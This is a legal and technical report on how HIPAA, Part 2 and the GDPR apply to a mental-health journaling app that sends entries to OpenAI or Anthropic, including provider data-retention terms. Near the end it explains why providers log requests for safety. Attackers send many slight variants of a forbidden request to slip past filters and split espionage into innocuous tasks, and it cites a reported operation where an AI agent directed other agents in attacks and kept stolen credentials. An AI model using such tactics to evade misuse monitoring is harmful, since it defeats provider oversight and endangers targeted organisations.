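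Such a clause can't change the entry's status under federal law, because the regulations define PHI and the parties can't contract out of them. It does affect the dispute that follows a mistake, because Anthropic could argue that it never owed the BAA's protections for that data and that the operator broke its warranty by sending it. Spencer adds that Anthropic may revise the guide without alerting customers, who must comply with the current version.

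The guide's limits on clinical use matter more for version B. Spencer reads the guide as barring customers from using the covered services to communicate with patients, and as advising against using them for diagnosis or treatment. If the bar applies to an operator's own app built on the API, a journal that replies to patients would violate it.

It isn't clear that the bar goes that far. Steinlin describes it as a restriction on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for an organisation's own staff, where excluding patients would make sense. Chat Data advertises patient-facing chatbots among the uses its Anthropic BAA supports, although the agreement it published dates from January 2024. An operator building version B on Claude should get Anthropic's answer in writing before the clinic gives the app to anyone.

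### One wrong key

Suppose the operator runs versions A and B from the same code. It has OpenAI's BAA for version B and sends patients' entries through the account the agreement covers, while consumers' entries go through an ordinary account. On a Friday, a developer restores a server from a backup that contains the ordinary account's API key. Until Monday, the entries of 620 patients go to OpenAI through the ordinary account. Nobody notices, because the responses still come from the same model.

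The operator's BAA with OpenAI doesn't apply here because it covers only the accounts OpenAI has set up for PHI. Holland & Hart describe a clinician who makes the equivalent mistake by switching from the hospital's approved chatbot to the same chatbot on a personal phone. The disclosure is impermissible in both cases, even though it was accidental.

HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The regulations list four factors for this assessment: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how much the risk to it has since been reduced.

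The operator has a reasonable case on some of these. OpenAI already owes it duties of confidentiality, and perhaps nobody there read the entries. The case is stronger if OpenAI agrees to delete its copies and confirms the deletion. But the entries are among the most sensitive kinds of health information, and an ordinary account's abuse-monitoring logs may contain them in full, so careful lawyers could disagree about the result.

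If the assessment doesn't rebut the presumption, the operator must notify the clinic, and the clinic must notify all 620 patients and HHS. If more than 500 of them live in the same state, the clinic must also notify prominent media outlets there. HHS can impose civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. Annual caps range from $25,000 to about $2 million, depending on how culpable the company was.

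HHS has pursued cases involving missing business associate agreements (BAAs). Ward and Smith's *Impact of Cloud-Based Software Service Providers on HIPAA Covered Entities* describes the case of Oregon Health & Science University, which stored electronic PHI on a cloud server without a BAA. The university paid $2.7 million in 2016, but the investigation also involved other potential violations, so the payment wasn't for the missing BAA alone.

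Anthropic's error messages probably wouldn't prevent use of the wrong key either, because they apply to accounts where the customer has turned on HIPAA restrictions. A better defence is to keep the ordinary account's key off any server that handles patients' entries. OpenAI's guide requires customers to use the special retention settings only for PHI unless OpenAI approves another use, which encourages some separation.

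Steinlin describes a similar failure that happens after the model has replied. An operator signs the right BAA, uses the right account and logs every prompt and reply for its audit records. It then sends those logs to a general monitoring service with no BAA, where engineers who have no need to see patients' entries can search them. Steinlin, who sells a product to fix this problem, regards logging as the source of most HIPAA failures with language models.

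### The stalled Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule. The current rule classifies many safeguards as either "required" or "addressable." A company may replace or omit an addressable safeguard if it documents why the safeguard isn't reasonable and appropriate for it. The proposal would remove most of that flexibility. It would also require business associates to confirm their technical safeguards in writing every year to customers such as clinics, in addition to the promises in their contracts.

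Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) called the proposed requirements prescriptive and strict, and reported in November 2025 that HHS still planned to finish the rule in May 2026. In December 2025, healthcare groups asked HHS to withdraw it. In a letter quoted by HIPAA Journal, they objected to the financial burden and asked for practical standards that HHS would develop with the industry.

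HHS did not finish the rule in May or withdraw it. It moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions and gave July 2027 as the new date for final action, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the proposal.

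An operator choosing a model provider in December 2026 therefore works under the older, more flexible security standards and the 2016 cloud guidance. According to Holland & Hart's advice on chatbots, the general duties to have a BAA, limit disclosures and report breaches already cover AI vendors, whether or not regulators write anything specific to AI.

### Addiction records and therapists' notes

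The woman's entry mentions a relapse, and federal rules known as 42 CFR Part 2 protect some records of treatment for substance use. These rules are generally stricter than HIPAA and apply in addition to it. They cover anything that identifies a person as having sought or received such treatment, including enrolment itself.

Like HIPAA, Part 2 depends on who holds the record. It applies to programmes that provide, and hold themselves out as providing, diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use disorders. A general clinic that supplies the journal to patients with depression doesn't become such a programme because one of them writes about drinking. If an addiction clinic supplies the journal, even a patient's presence on the list of users is protected information.

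An addiction clinic generally needs a patient's written consent to disclose her records. Holland & Hart describe an exception for service companies that acknowledge in a written agreement that Part 2 binds them. A clinic can use its BAA for this purpose if it contains the necessary terms, but an ordinary BAA may lack them, and OpenAI's November 2024 agreement doesn't mention Part 2. Before sending the first prompt, an operator working for an addiction clinic would need to settle with both the clinic and the model provider how Part 2 applies.

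HIPAA also gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a mental health professional writes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the main medical record. The clinic generally needs the patient's specific authorisation to disclose them, even to a business associate. Her journal doesn't qualify, because she wrote it herself. If Dr Hale kept such notes on their sessions and pasted them into the same app for a summary, the clinic would probably need the patient's authorisation first, even if every company in the chain had signed a BAA.

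## European law: controllers, processors and health data

In version C, the operator sells the journal to consumers in Germany, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers the woman's entry. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles information about an identifiable person, whether or not a clinic is involved. Even an operator in San Francisco must comply if it offers the app to people in the EU.

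A company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The app's operator is a controller because it designed a journal that replies and chose to send the entries to an outside model. OpenAI describes itself as its customers' processor. Under that description, the cloud hosts and moderation firms it hires are sub-processors.

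Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on consent or health data. The maximum is half that for most failures involving contracts, security and breach notices. An affected user can also sue for compensation, which HIPAA doesn't allow.

### Health data by deduction

Article 9 forbids companies to process special category data, which include data on health and sex life, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Her first entry plainly concerns her health because it names two antidepressants and a relapse, but "Slept badly" is less obviously health data.

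In the leading case, the owner of Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy, sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and a rival pharmacist sued because customers had no chance to consent to the use of their health data. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) treats a customer's name, address and order details as health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription. This applies even if the seller has to deduce the illness from the medicine, the deduction may be wrong, or the customer may be buying for somebody else. Extracts in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a law firm's commentary, show that the judges relied on the purpose of Article 9, to give people greater protection against especially serious intrusions.

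If an order for hay fever tablets is health data, an entry such as "slept badly" in a mental health journal probably is too, even before the operator's software attaches a profile containing drug names. The customer list may also be health data, because a subscription to a depression app links a name to a likely condition.

The Court of Justice of the EU has also ruled that national law may let competitors challenge a GDPR breach as an unfair commercial practice. In Germany, the operator of a rival journaling app could therefore sue version C's operator even if no regulator or user had taken action.

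The journal contains other people's data as well. In Case C-184/20 (2022), about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the same court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the line about living with Ben may be special category data. If she writes next week that Ben has started seeing a psychiatrist, the operator will hold health data about a man who has never opened the app. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity covers her as the writer, but not the companies that process what she writes. She can't consent for Ben, and none of the other exceptions fits well. Regulators seem unlikely to enforce a strict reading, which would make ordinary email services unlawful, but the regulation doesn't make clear how the operator can lawfully process Ben's data.

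### Explicit consent and a lawful basis

The realistic exception for a consumer app is explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a). The healthcare exception requires a professional bound by secrecy to take responsibility for the data. A therapist's practice could rely on it, but the journal can't because it has no such professional. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only when that person can't consent, so it might cover a message sent during an overdose but not an ordinary entry.

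Consent is explicit only if the user makes an express statement, so a clause in the terms of service or a tap on "save" is not enough. The operator could show a screen with an unticked consent box and a notice that OpenAI will receive new and older entries and a stored profile. A screen designed to satisfy Apple's rule on outside AI could do much of this if it also meets the GDPR's conditions.

Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if the app refuses to store a diary unless the user agrees to AI processing. A diary works without a language model, so the safer design lets users who refuse keep writing and turns off only the replies. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a user withdraws consent, the operator must stop sending entries to the model, although earlier transfers remain lawful.

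Explicit consent lifts the ban in Article 9, but the operator also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. The Court of Justice confirmed in Case C-667/21 (2023), about a medical service for German health insurers, that processing health data requires both an Article 9 exception and an Article 6 basis. The operator can ask for a single consent that covers both articles, or it can argue under Article 6 that it must process the entries to deliver the replies the user subscribed to. Article 6 also has a flexible basis called "legitimate interests", which companies often use for fraud prevention and security, but Article 9 has no equivalent.

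### The contract with the model provider

Under Article 28, the operator may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of proper security and compliance, and it needs a written contract with each. The regulation lists what the contract must contain, but in practice the provider drafts it. The operator accepts OpenAI's addendum by clicking "I agree" or just by using the service. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, its addendum is part of its commercial terms, so a customer accepts both together.

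| What Article 28 requires | What OpenAI's addendum provides |
|---|---|
| The processor acts only on documented instructions | The contract itself and the customer's settings count as the instructions |
| The customer authorises sub-processors | The customer approves the current list in advance and has 30 days to object to additions |
| Sub-processors take on the same duties | Sub-processors take on "comparable" duties, and OpenAI is liable for them up to the contract's limits |
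| The processor helps with users' requests | OpenAI tells the customer about requests and may redirect users to it |
| The processor deletes or returns data when the service ends | OpenAI does so at the customer's instruction, unless the law requires it to keep them |
| The processor allows audits | One a year at most, at the customer's expense; OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports where the law permits |

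The operator's right to object to a sub-processor is limited. If the operator doesn't want a new moderation firm to see journal entries, OpenAI will try to find an alternative that it considers commercially feasible. If they can't agree within 30 days, either may end the contract, so the operator's choice is then to accept the firm or leave. The operator could also miss the change, because OpenAI may announce it in a blog post and emails only customers who subscribe to updates.

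The contract must also state what type of personal data it covers. OpenAI's standard description is written on the assumption that sensitive data will arrive only unexpectedly. If an operator leaves that description uncorrected, the contract misdescribes the main data the operator sends.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar the company from training models on customers' content, which rules out one way a provider could use the entries for its own purposes. An operator that uses Claude through another company's platform has to check that platform's terms against Article 28 instead.

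### How far down the chain the operator must check

National regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) answers questions from the Danish regulator about long chains of subcontractors. Controllers should know the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, however far down the chain, and what each one does. This applies even to low-risk processing, and the processor should supply the information without being asked.

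OpenAI's public list of subprocessors gives each company's name, the products it supports, and the place and purpose of its processing. The operator would need to ask OpenAI for contact people and details of any further subcontractors. The EDPB expects processors to actively notify customers of changes, so relying on a blog post looks risky for OpenAI too.

The operator must check these companies more thoroughly when the risk is higher, and special category data raise the risk. It can start from what OpenAI tells it, but it should ask for more when an answer is incomplete or raises doubts. It doesn't have to collect every subcontract routinely, but it should request one if, say, a moderation firm has just suffered a breach, and check samples of the others. The EDPB adds that a contract alone can't prove that a company has put its promised safeguards in place.

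The controller makes the final decision about each sub-processor and remains responsible for it. This prevents a company from escaping its duties by outsourcing. But a journaling start-up has limited ability to check its sub-processors, and is unlikely to inspect Microsoft's data centres, for example. It will mostly read audit reports, choose the most protective settings, and record why it considered them sufficient.

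### Who decides on monitoring for misuse?

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The hardest question in version C is probably whether this applies to OpenAI when it keeps and reviews its abuse-monitoring logs.

OpenAI can argue that it monitors on the customer's instructions, because its addendum makes the agreement between the companies part of the customer's documented instructions, and the customer has chosen a service that includes monitoring. Under the EDPB's earlier guidelines on controllers and processors, a controller can adopt a standard service designed by someone else, as long as it understands and approves how the service works. Processors also have their own duty to keep data secure, and monitoring can protect the operator and its users, for example by revealing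 that a thief is using the operator's API key. Similarly, few people would call a hosting company a controller because it scans its servers for malware.

However, the companies' roles depend on the facts, and the label in a contract doesn't bind a regulator. OpenAI writes the usage policies, decides what counts as misuse, chooses the reviewers and sets how long the logs are kept. The operator needs OpenAI's approval to keep its text out of those logs. It's strange to call these terms the operator's instructions when OpenAI wrote them and the operator can't withdraw them. The EDPB treats the choice of recipients as an "essential means" of processing, which is for the controller to decide, and it classed the storage period the same way in earlier guidelines.

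The benefits of keeping logs longer support the same conclusion. Protecting OpenAI's services or other people may be a good reason to do so, but it has little to do with answering a journal entry. The EDPB has also rejected a similar argument about government orders. A contract may allow a processor to depart from the controller's instructions when the law or a binding order requires it, but that permission isn't itself an instruction from the controller.

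The opinion doesn't address roles, so it doesn't settle these arguments. The GDPR assigns roles separately for each kind of processing, so the same company could be a processor for one activity and a controller for another. Running an automatic filter on a prompt while the model answers it fits the role of processor fairly well. Keeping the text afterwards so that people can enforce OpenAI's policies looks more like a controller's activity. OpenAI already calls itself an independent controller for some advertising data, and it could do the same here.

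OpenAI has a good reason to avoid being a controller. As a controller, it would need its own lawful basis, and its legitimate interest in preventing misuse might be enough under Article 6. For health data it would also need an exception under Article 9, which has none for legitimate interests. OpenAI has no relationship with the woman and hasn't asked for her consent. The operator would also have a problem, because it would be disclosing her health data to a second controller.

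The operator could ask for consent on OpenAI's behalf and explain that OpenAI may keep and review entries to detect misuse. But every user must be able to withdraw that consent, so anyone who planned to misuse the model could opt out of the monitoring. The exception for "substantial public interest" would suit the purpose better, but it applies only where EU or national law provides for the processing and includes safeguards. Until a regulator or court settles the matter, an operator can reduce the risk by getting OpenAI's approval to keep text out of the logs.

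### Sending entries without a name

An operator might remove the woman's name before sending anything, to avoid these problems. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation if someone can still connect the text to her using information held separately. The operator can, since it has to show her the reply.

Whether pseudonymised data are personal data for the recipient depends on the circumstances. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form without having told the writers that it would. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such data aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. If the recipient can't reasonably identify the writer, the data may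 not be personal data for that recipient.

The same ruling limits how far this helps the operator. The duty to inform people depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. The SRB therefore had to tell the writers about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The operator must likewise tell the woman about OpenAI, even if OpenAI could never identify her. The case arose under the separate data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this law's definitions match the GDPR's.

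A model provider could plausibly argue that a single question about venlafaxine isn't personal data when the provider holds it, but that argument is harder to make for weeks of journal entries. An operator that dropped the Article 28 contract because it removes users' names would be relying on no entry ever identifying its writer.

### Impact assessments and named recipients

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a company starts processing that is likely to create a high risk, including large-scale processing of health data. The German authorities' list of cases that need one also includes AI that steers interactions with people. For the journal, the operator would have to describe how data gets from the phone to the model, explain why each part of the prompt is necessary, identify the risks and set out its safeguards. The weeks of old entries sent with "slept badly" would be hard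 to justify if the model could answer as well without them. If the assessment still shows a high risk after the safeguards, the operator must consult its regulator before it starts processing.

OpenAI promises reasonable help with these assessments, but the operator has to write its own. An assessment is worth doing even if the operator of a tiny app could argue that its processing isn't large-scale, because much of the same information belongs in the consent screen.

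Article 13 lets the operator tell users the categories of recipient instead of their names. But the EDPB points out that the regulators' guidelines treat names as the normal choice. An operator that gives only categories should be as specific as possible about the recipients' activities, sector and location, and "AI services" is not specific enough.

The woman can also ask the operator who has received her data. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that someone who requests access to their data is entitled to the actual names of the recipients, unless the controller can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Processors count as recipients, so the operator's reply should name the model provider and the sub-processors that received her entries. The operator normally has a month to reply.

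### The 72-hour notice

Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", and OpenAI's addendum uses the same standard with no limit in hours.

Suppose OpenAI discovers on Monday that someone has copied part of its logs, and tells the operator at ten on Thursday morning. Under the EDPB's guidance on breaches, the operator generally becomes aware of a breach when its processor informs it, so the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator is ten on Sunday morning. If the operator doesn't yet know which users are affected, it can send a first report and add details later. It must also tell users without undue delay if the risk to them is high, and the risk seems certain to be high for readable entries about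 relapses and antidepressants.

Under the GDPR, an operator acting as controller generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, much less than the 60 days HIPAA allows each company. But the operator may learn of the breach late, because the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for a processor or sub-processor to report it. An operator with enough bargaining power should ask for one in the contract.

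### Transfers to the United States

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). When OpenAI's Irish subsidiary sends the German data outside this area, it relies either on a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or on the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a fixed set of promises between the sender and the recipient.

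The Commission adopted such a decision in 2023 for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, and many companies therefore keep the standard clauses as a fallback. These clauses require the sender to check whether American law would undermine the promises they contain.

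OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, as the sender, would prepare that assessment. The EDPB expects the operator to review it and be able to show it to a regulator. OpenAI promises to follow instructions unless "applicable law" requires otherwise, which could include American law. In its opinion, the EDPB considers it unlikely that a similar exception for any law or government order is enough on its own for data sent abroad. The standard clauses help because they distinguish between foreign laws that respect European protections and those that don't.

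The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the rules on health data, processors and the 72-hour notice. OpenAI handles British data through its American company rather than its Irish one, using the standard clauses with a UK addendum. Anthropic also incorporates this addendum. British law has specific conditions for using health data to prevent crime or protect people at risk, so a provider in the UK may have a better argument for some monitoring without consent.

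### The Replika fine

The best-known European penalty against a companion app concerns more basic failures. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, offers an AI friend, partner or mentor that Luka said could improve users' mood. The Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in April 2025.

The authority found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a lawful basis for the various ways it used people's data. It also found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that the company had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude children. Luka later introduced age checks, but the authority found faults in those too. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind the service.

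For version C, the decision confirms that an American company can't avoid the GDPR by having no European office, and that "we need the data to run the app" is too vague a justification. The operator should be able to give a lawful basis for each use, such as storing entries, generating replies and improving its software. The fine didn't depend on whether a model provider that receives prompts is a processor or a controller, so the decision gives little guidance on the abuse-monitoring logs.

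### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR and several other laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Members of the European Parliament presented their first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Member states announced their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), and one of Parliament's committees has a vote on an opinion scheduled for 10 November (MediaLaws, *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker*). The Council and Parliament can't start negotiating until Parliament has agreed its position, so none of the proposed changes to the GDPR is law yet.

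The change most relevant to model providers was the Commission's proposal to state in the GDPR that information isn't personal data for a company merely because somebody else could identify the person. This would have given a provider receiving entries without names firmer grounds for treating them as outside the regulation. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected the proposal and kept the existing definition of personal data, adding wording on pseudonymisation. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

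The Commission also proposed giving companies 96 hours to report a breach and requiring a report only when the risk is high. A leak of journal entries would still meet that threshold. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council supports simpler rules on informing people in some "low risk" situations, but an operator would struggle to put a mental health journal in that category.

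Another proposal would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. The Council has added safeguards, but the privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" and warns of massive loopholes. The Commission's draft was aimed mainly at sensitive data that end up in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, and it would require developers to remove any they find unless that took disproportionate effort. A journal that invites people to write about their health collects such data on purpose, so version C's operator would probably still need explicit consent.

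## What model providers and apps keep, and for how long

The GDPR requires version C's operator to tell users how long it will keep their data, or how it decides that period. A single figure would be wrong, because the companies in the chain keep several kinds of copy, and a setting that removes one kind often leaves the others.

### Copies at the model provider

By default, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for nearly all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it.

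In a journaling app, a sentence can stay in those logs for longer than 30 days because later prompts repeat it. Suppose the woman writes about her relapse on 1 December and the software attaches the last three weeks of entries to every prompt. The last prompt containing that entry goes out on 22 December, so OpenAI may have a copy until 21 January. If the software has also added the relapse to her stored profile, it sends a new copy every time she writes, and OpenAI may have one until 30 days after she stops using the app.

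How long providers keep application state depends on the feature. OpenAI stores replies from its Responses API, one of its main interfaces for app developers, for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. It keeps saved conversations until the operator deletes them. Anthropic keeps batches of queued requests for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the operator deletes them or they reach an expiry date the operator set.

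A single voice journal entry could fall under more than one retention rule. OpenAI stores neither the recording nor the transcript when it turns speech into text, but the app then sends the transcript to a language model, where it enters the ordinary 30-day log. If the app reads the reply aloud using OpenAI's text-to-speech service, that service also has a 30-day log.

OpenAI may cache the numbers its model has computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds the numbers from its own models in memory and deletes them soon after the cache expires.

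Automatic safety checks also leave records. OpenAI's HIPAA guide describes them as metadata, such as the type of classifier, dates, counts and confidence scores, without any of the customer's text or summaries of it. The guide sets no limit on how long OpenAI keeps them. Anthropic keeps equivalent records even under zero data retention (ZDR). If a provider linked a run of high self-harm scores to the woman's safety identifier, it could infer a lot about her health, even though the scores contain nothing she wrote.

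### The operator's own copies

The operator usually keeps the entry longest. Zero data retention (ZDR) at the model provider doesn't affect the operator's database, backups or logs, so an app that advertises it may be describing only what the provider does.

Crash reports are easy to overlook. If the operator's software fails during a request, an error-tracking service may record the data it was processing, including the prompt, unless the developers have set the service to remove message text. For example, a network timeout could cause the service to store a user's entry about an overdose.

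Monitoring tools can also receive data that never passes through the provider. With Anthropic's feature for exporting activity records, some records go straight from the operator's systems to the monitoring service, and Anthropic can't delete them, whatever its arrangement with the operator. The same problem arises if the journal's model can call outside services, such as a sleep tracker. Each service keeps what it receives under its own terms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic extends zero data retention (ZDR) to those services.

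When the woman deletes an entry, the operator has to remove it from its database and from any profile, log or saved conversation that contains it. Deleting a conversation saved at OpenAI requires a separate request.

### The standard terms compared

The terms below are as of early December 2026. Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, for which it has stricter storage rules. The last column applies to operators that buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version of Google's service that Google manages.

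| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Claude run by Amazon or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default period | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | At least 30 days for Covered Models; assume 30 days for others | Cloud company's terms; at least 30 days for Covered Models |
| Can the company's staff read it? | Yes, text in the logs | For Covered Models, only approved reviewers, for example after an automatic flag | Cloud company's terms |
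| Used for training? | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Cloud company's terms |
| Is ZDR available? | With approval, for eligible features | With approval; Covered Models need a special arrangement | Cloud company's terms; Covered Models need a special arrangement |
| Main exceptions to ZDR | Legal duties, images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, features that store content | Legal duties, flagged text (up to two years), features that store content | Cloud company's terms |

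This report says "assume" for Anthropic's other models because Anthropic's documentation is hard to reconcile. Anthropic states that it doesn't retain conversations by default, except for Covered Models. But it also calls 30-day retention "standard" and describes ZDR as distinct from its default and available only on request. Customers would have little reason to request ZDR if Anthropic already stored nothing. An operator should get the retention period for its own account in writing before stating one in a privacy notice.

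Anthropic's two-year exception matters more for mental health apps than for most others. If its automated systems flag a session for possible misuse, Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, even if the operator has zero data retention (ZDR) or a HIPAA-ready account. Most journal entries won't resemble misuse, but one about stockpiled tablets might, and Anthropic could then keep one of the user's most sensitive entries because of a false alarm.

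Amazon and Google hold the retained text for the Claude services they run. Anthropic is the processor for Microsoft's service. An operator whose Microsoft subscription has zero data retention needs a separate subscription to use Covered Models.

### OpenAI's alternatives to the 30-day log

An operator can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring, under which OpenAI leaves the operator's text out of its abuse-monitoring logs. In rare cases, OpenAI may still keep images and files. Features that store content, such as saved conversations, continue to store it. The operator becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

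Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps text out of the logs in the same way. It also turns off storage in OpenAI's two main interfaces for generating replies, even if the developer requests it in code. An app that relied on OpenAI to store the previous reply would have to resend the conversation history itself.

Operators can choose between those two options once OpenAI has approved them, but OpenAI can also withdraw a model from both. As one replacement, OpenAI may impose Safety Retention on a particular customer, with written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI then keeps any text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that text. OpenAI treats the rest of the customer's text as before.

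Private Safety Processing, introduced in 2026, is meant to find misuse that spans many requests without OpenAI's staff reading any of them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account based on OpenAI's set-up guide, describes the version that OpenAI combines with ZDR. A classifier or a sampling rule selects a prompt and its reply, and the system encrypts them and writes them to the operator's own cloud storage. They expire after 30 days, and the operator must not shorten that period. OpenAI keeps an index of the records. If something looks wrong, its staff see the category and severity of the alert.

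In the other form, Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. This is the arrangement in the HIPAA guide that keeps prompts in the logs.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the August post that previewed Private Retention, described storage at OpenAI with encryption keys that only the customer would hold, so OpenAI's staff would be unable to read the text. The current terms for Private Retention mention encryption but don't specify who holds the keys. They also allow staff to review text when the law requires it, which would be impossible if only the customer could decrypt it. An operator offered Private Retention should ask who holds the keys, to find out whether OpenAI is unable to read a user's journal or has only agreed not to.

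OpenAI also lets approved customers turn these controls off for individual projects within their account, so a company can truthfully say it has ZDR while its journaling app runs in a project without it.

Version C's operator has an extra reason to apply, because OpenAI stores data in Europe only for customers with one of these arrangements. OpenAI charges 10% more for using newer models this way.

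### Why a saved conversation survives ZDR

ZDR controls what OpenAI logs to look for misuse and switches off optional storage in certain interfaces, but it can't switch off storage in features designed to store data. OpenAI therefore lists threads, saved conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections as ineligible for ZDR. If an operator with ZDR saves each user's conversation as a "thread" at OpenAI to avoid resending weeks of entries, OpenAI keeps the thread until the operator deletes it. An app might well use a document collection to give its companion a long-term memory.

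OpenAI removes threads from its servers 30 days after the operator deletes them and keeps undeleted threads indefinitely. If the woman closes her account and the operator erases only its own database, her whole journal could remain at OpenAI for years.

Anthropic's similarly named feature works very differently. It holds message threads in memory, encrypted, and deletes them within an hour of their last use. Anthropic still doesn't count the threads as eligible for ZDR, and it rejects some ZDR customers' requests that use them.

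Anthropic warns customers with ZDR, though, not to expect an error when they use most ineligible features. It treats using such a feature as choosing to forgo ZDR for that data. A developer could do this by adding one line of code, without the knowledge of whoever wrote the privacy notice.

### The 2026 dispute over safety logs

Until June 2026, an operator with zero data retention (ZDR) could use Anthropic's best generally available models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began requiring 30 days' retention for it and other "Mythos-class" models. The rule applies on every cloud platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six so far: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and three versions of Mythos that only approved partners can use. Older models kept their existing terms.

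Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the change by pointing to misuse that is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each may look like an isolated failure. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of tasks that each seem harmless. A system that discards each request after checking it can't link related requests.

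In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem, and one of its policy staff gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and remote access in another. But OpenAI argued that requiring customers to let a provider keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that such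 storage is awkward to approve under the GDPR and under health and financial rules.

Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, partly because adding another company that stores data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the operator can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the logs there for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send any alerts to the operator. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR.

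OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in stages on 22 September, according to Convective. EFS took longer. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers. EFS is in public beta for eligible organisations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google among the places that offer it, with Microsoft to follow. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards. As of early December, the 30-day rule remains the default for Covered Models, and EFS is the main way to avoid it.

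The two companies therefore have similar designs. Both can leave the text in the customer's storage, analyse it automatically and send alerts that don't include prompts.

### How good the arguments are

The safety case for keeping some record is strong. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Checking requests one at a time would be a poor way to detect such an operation.

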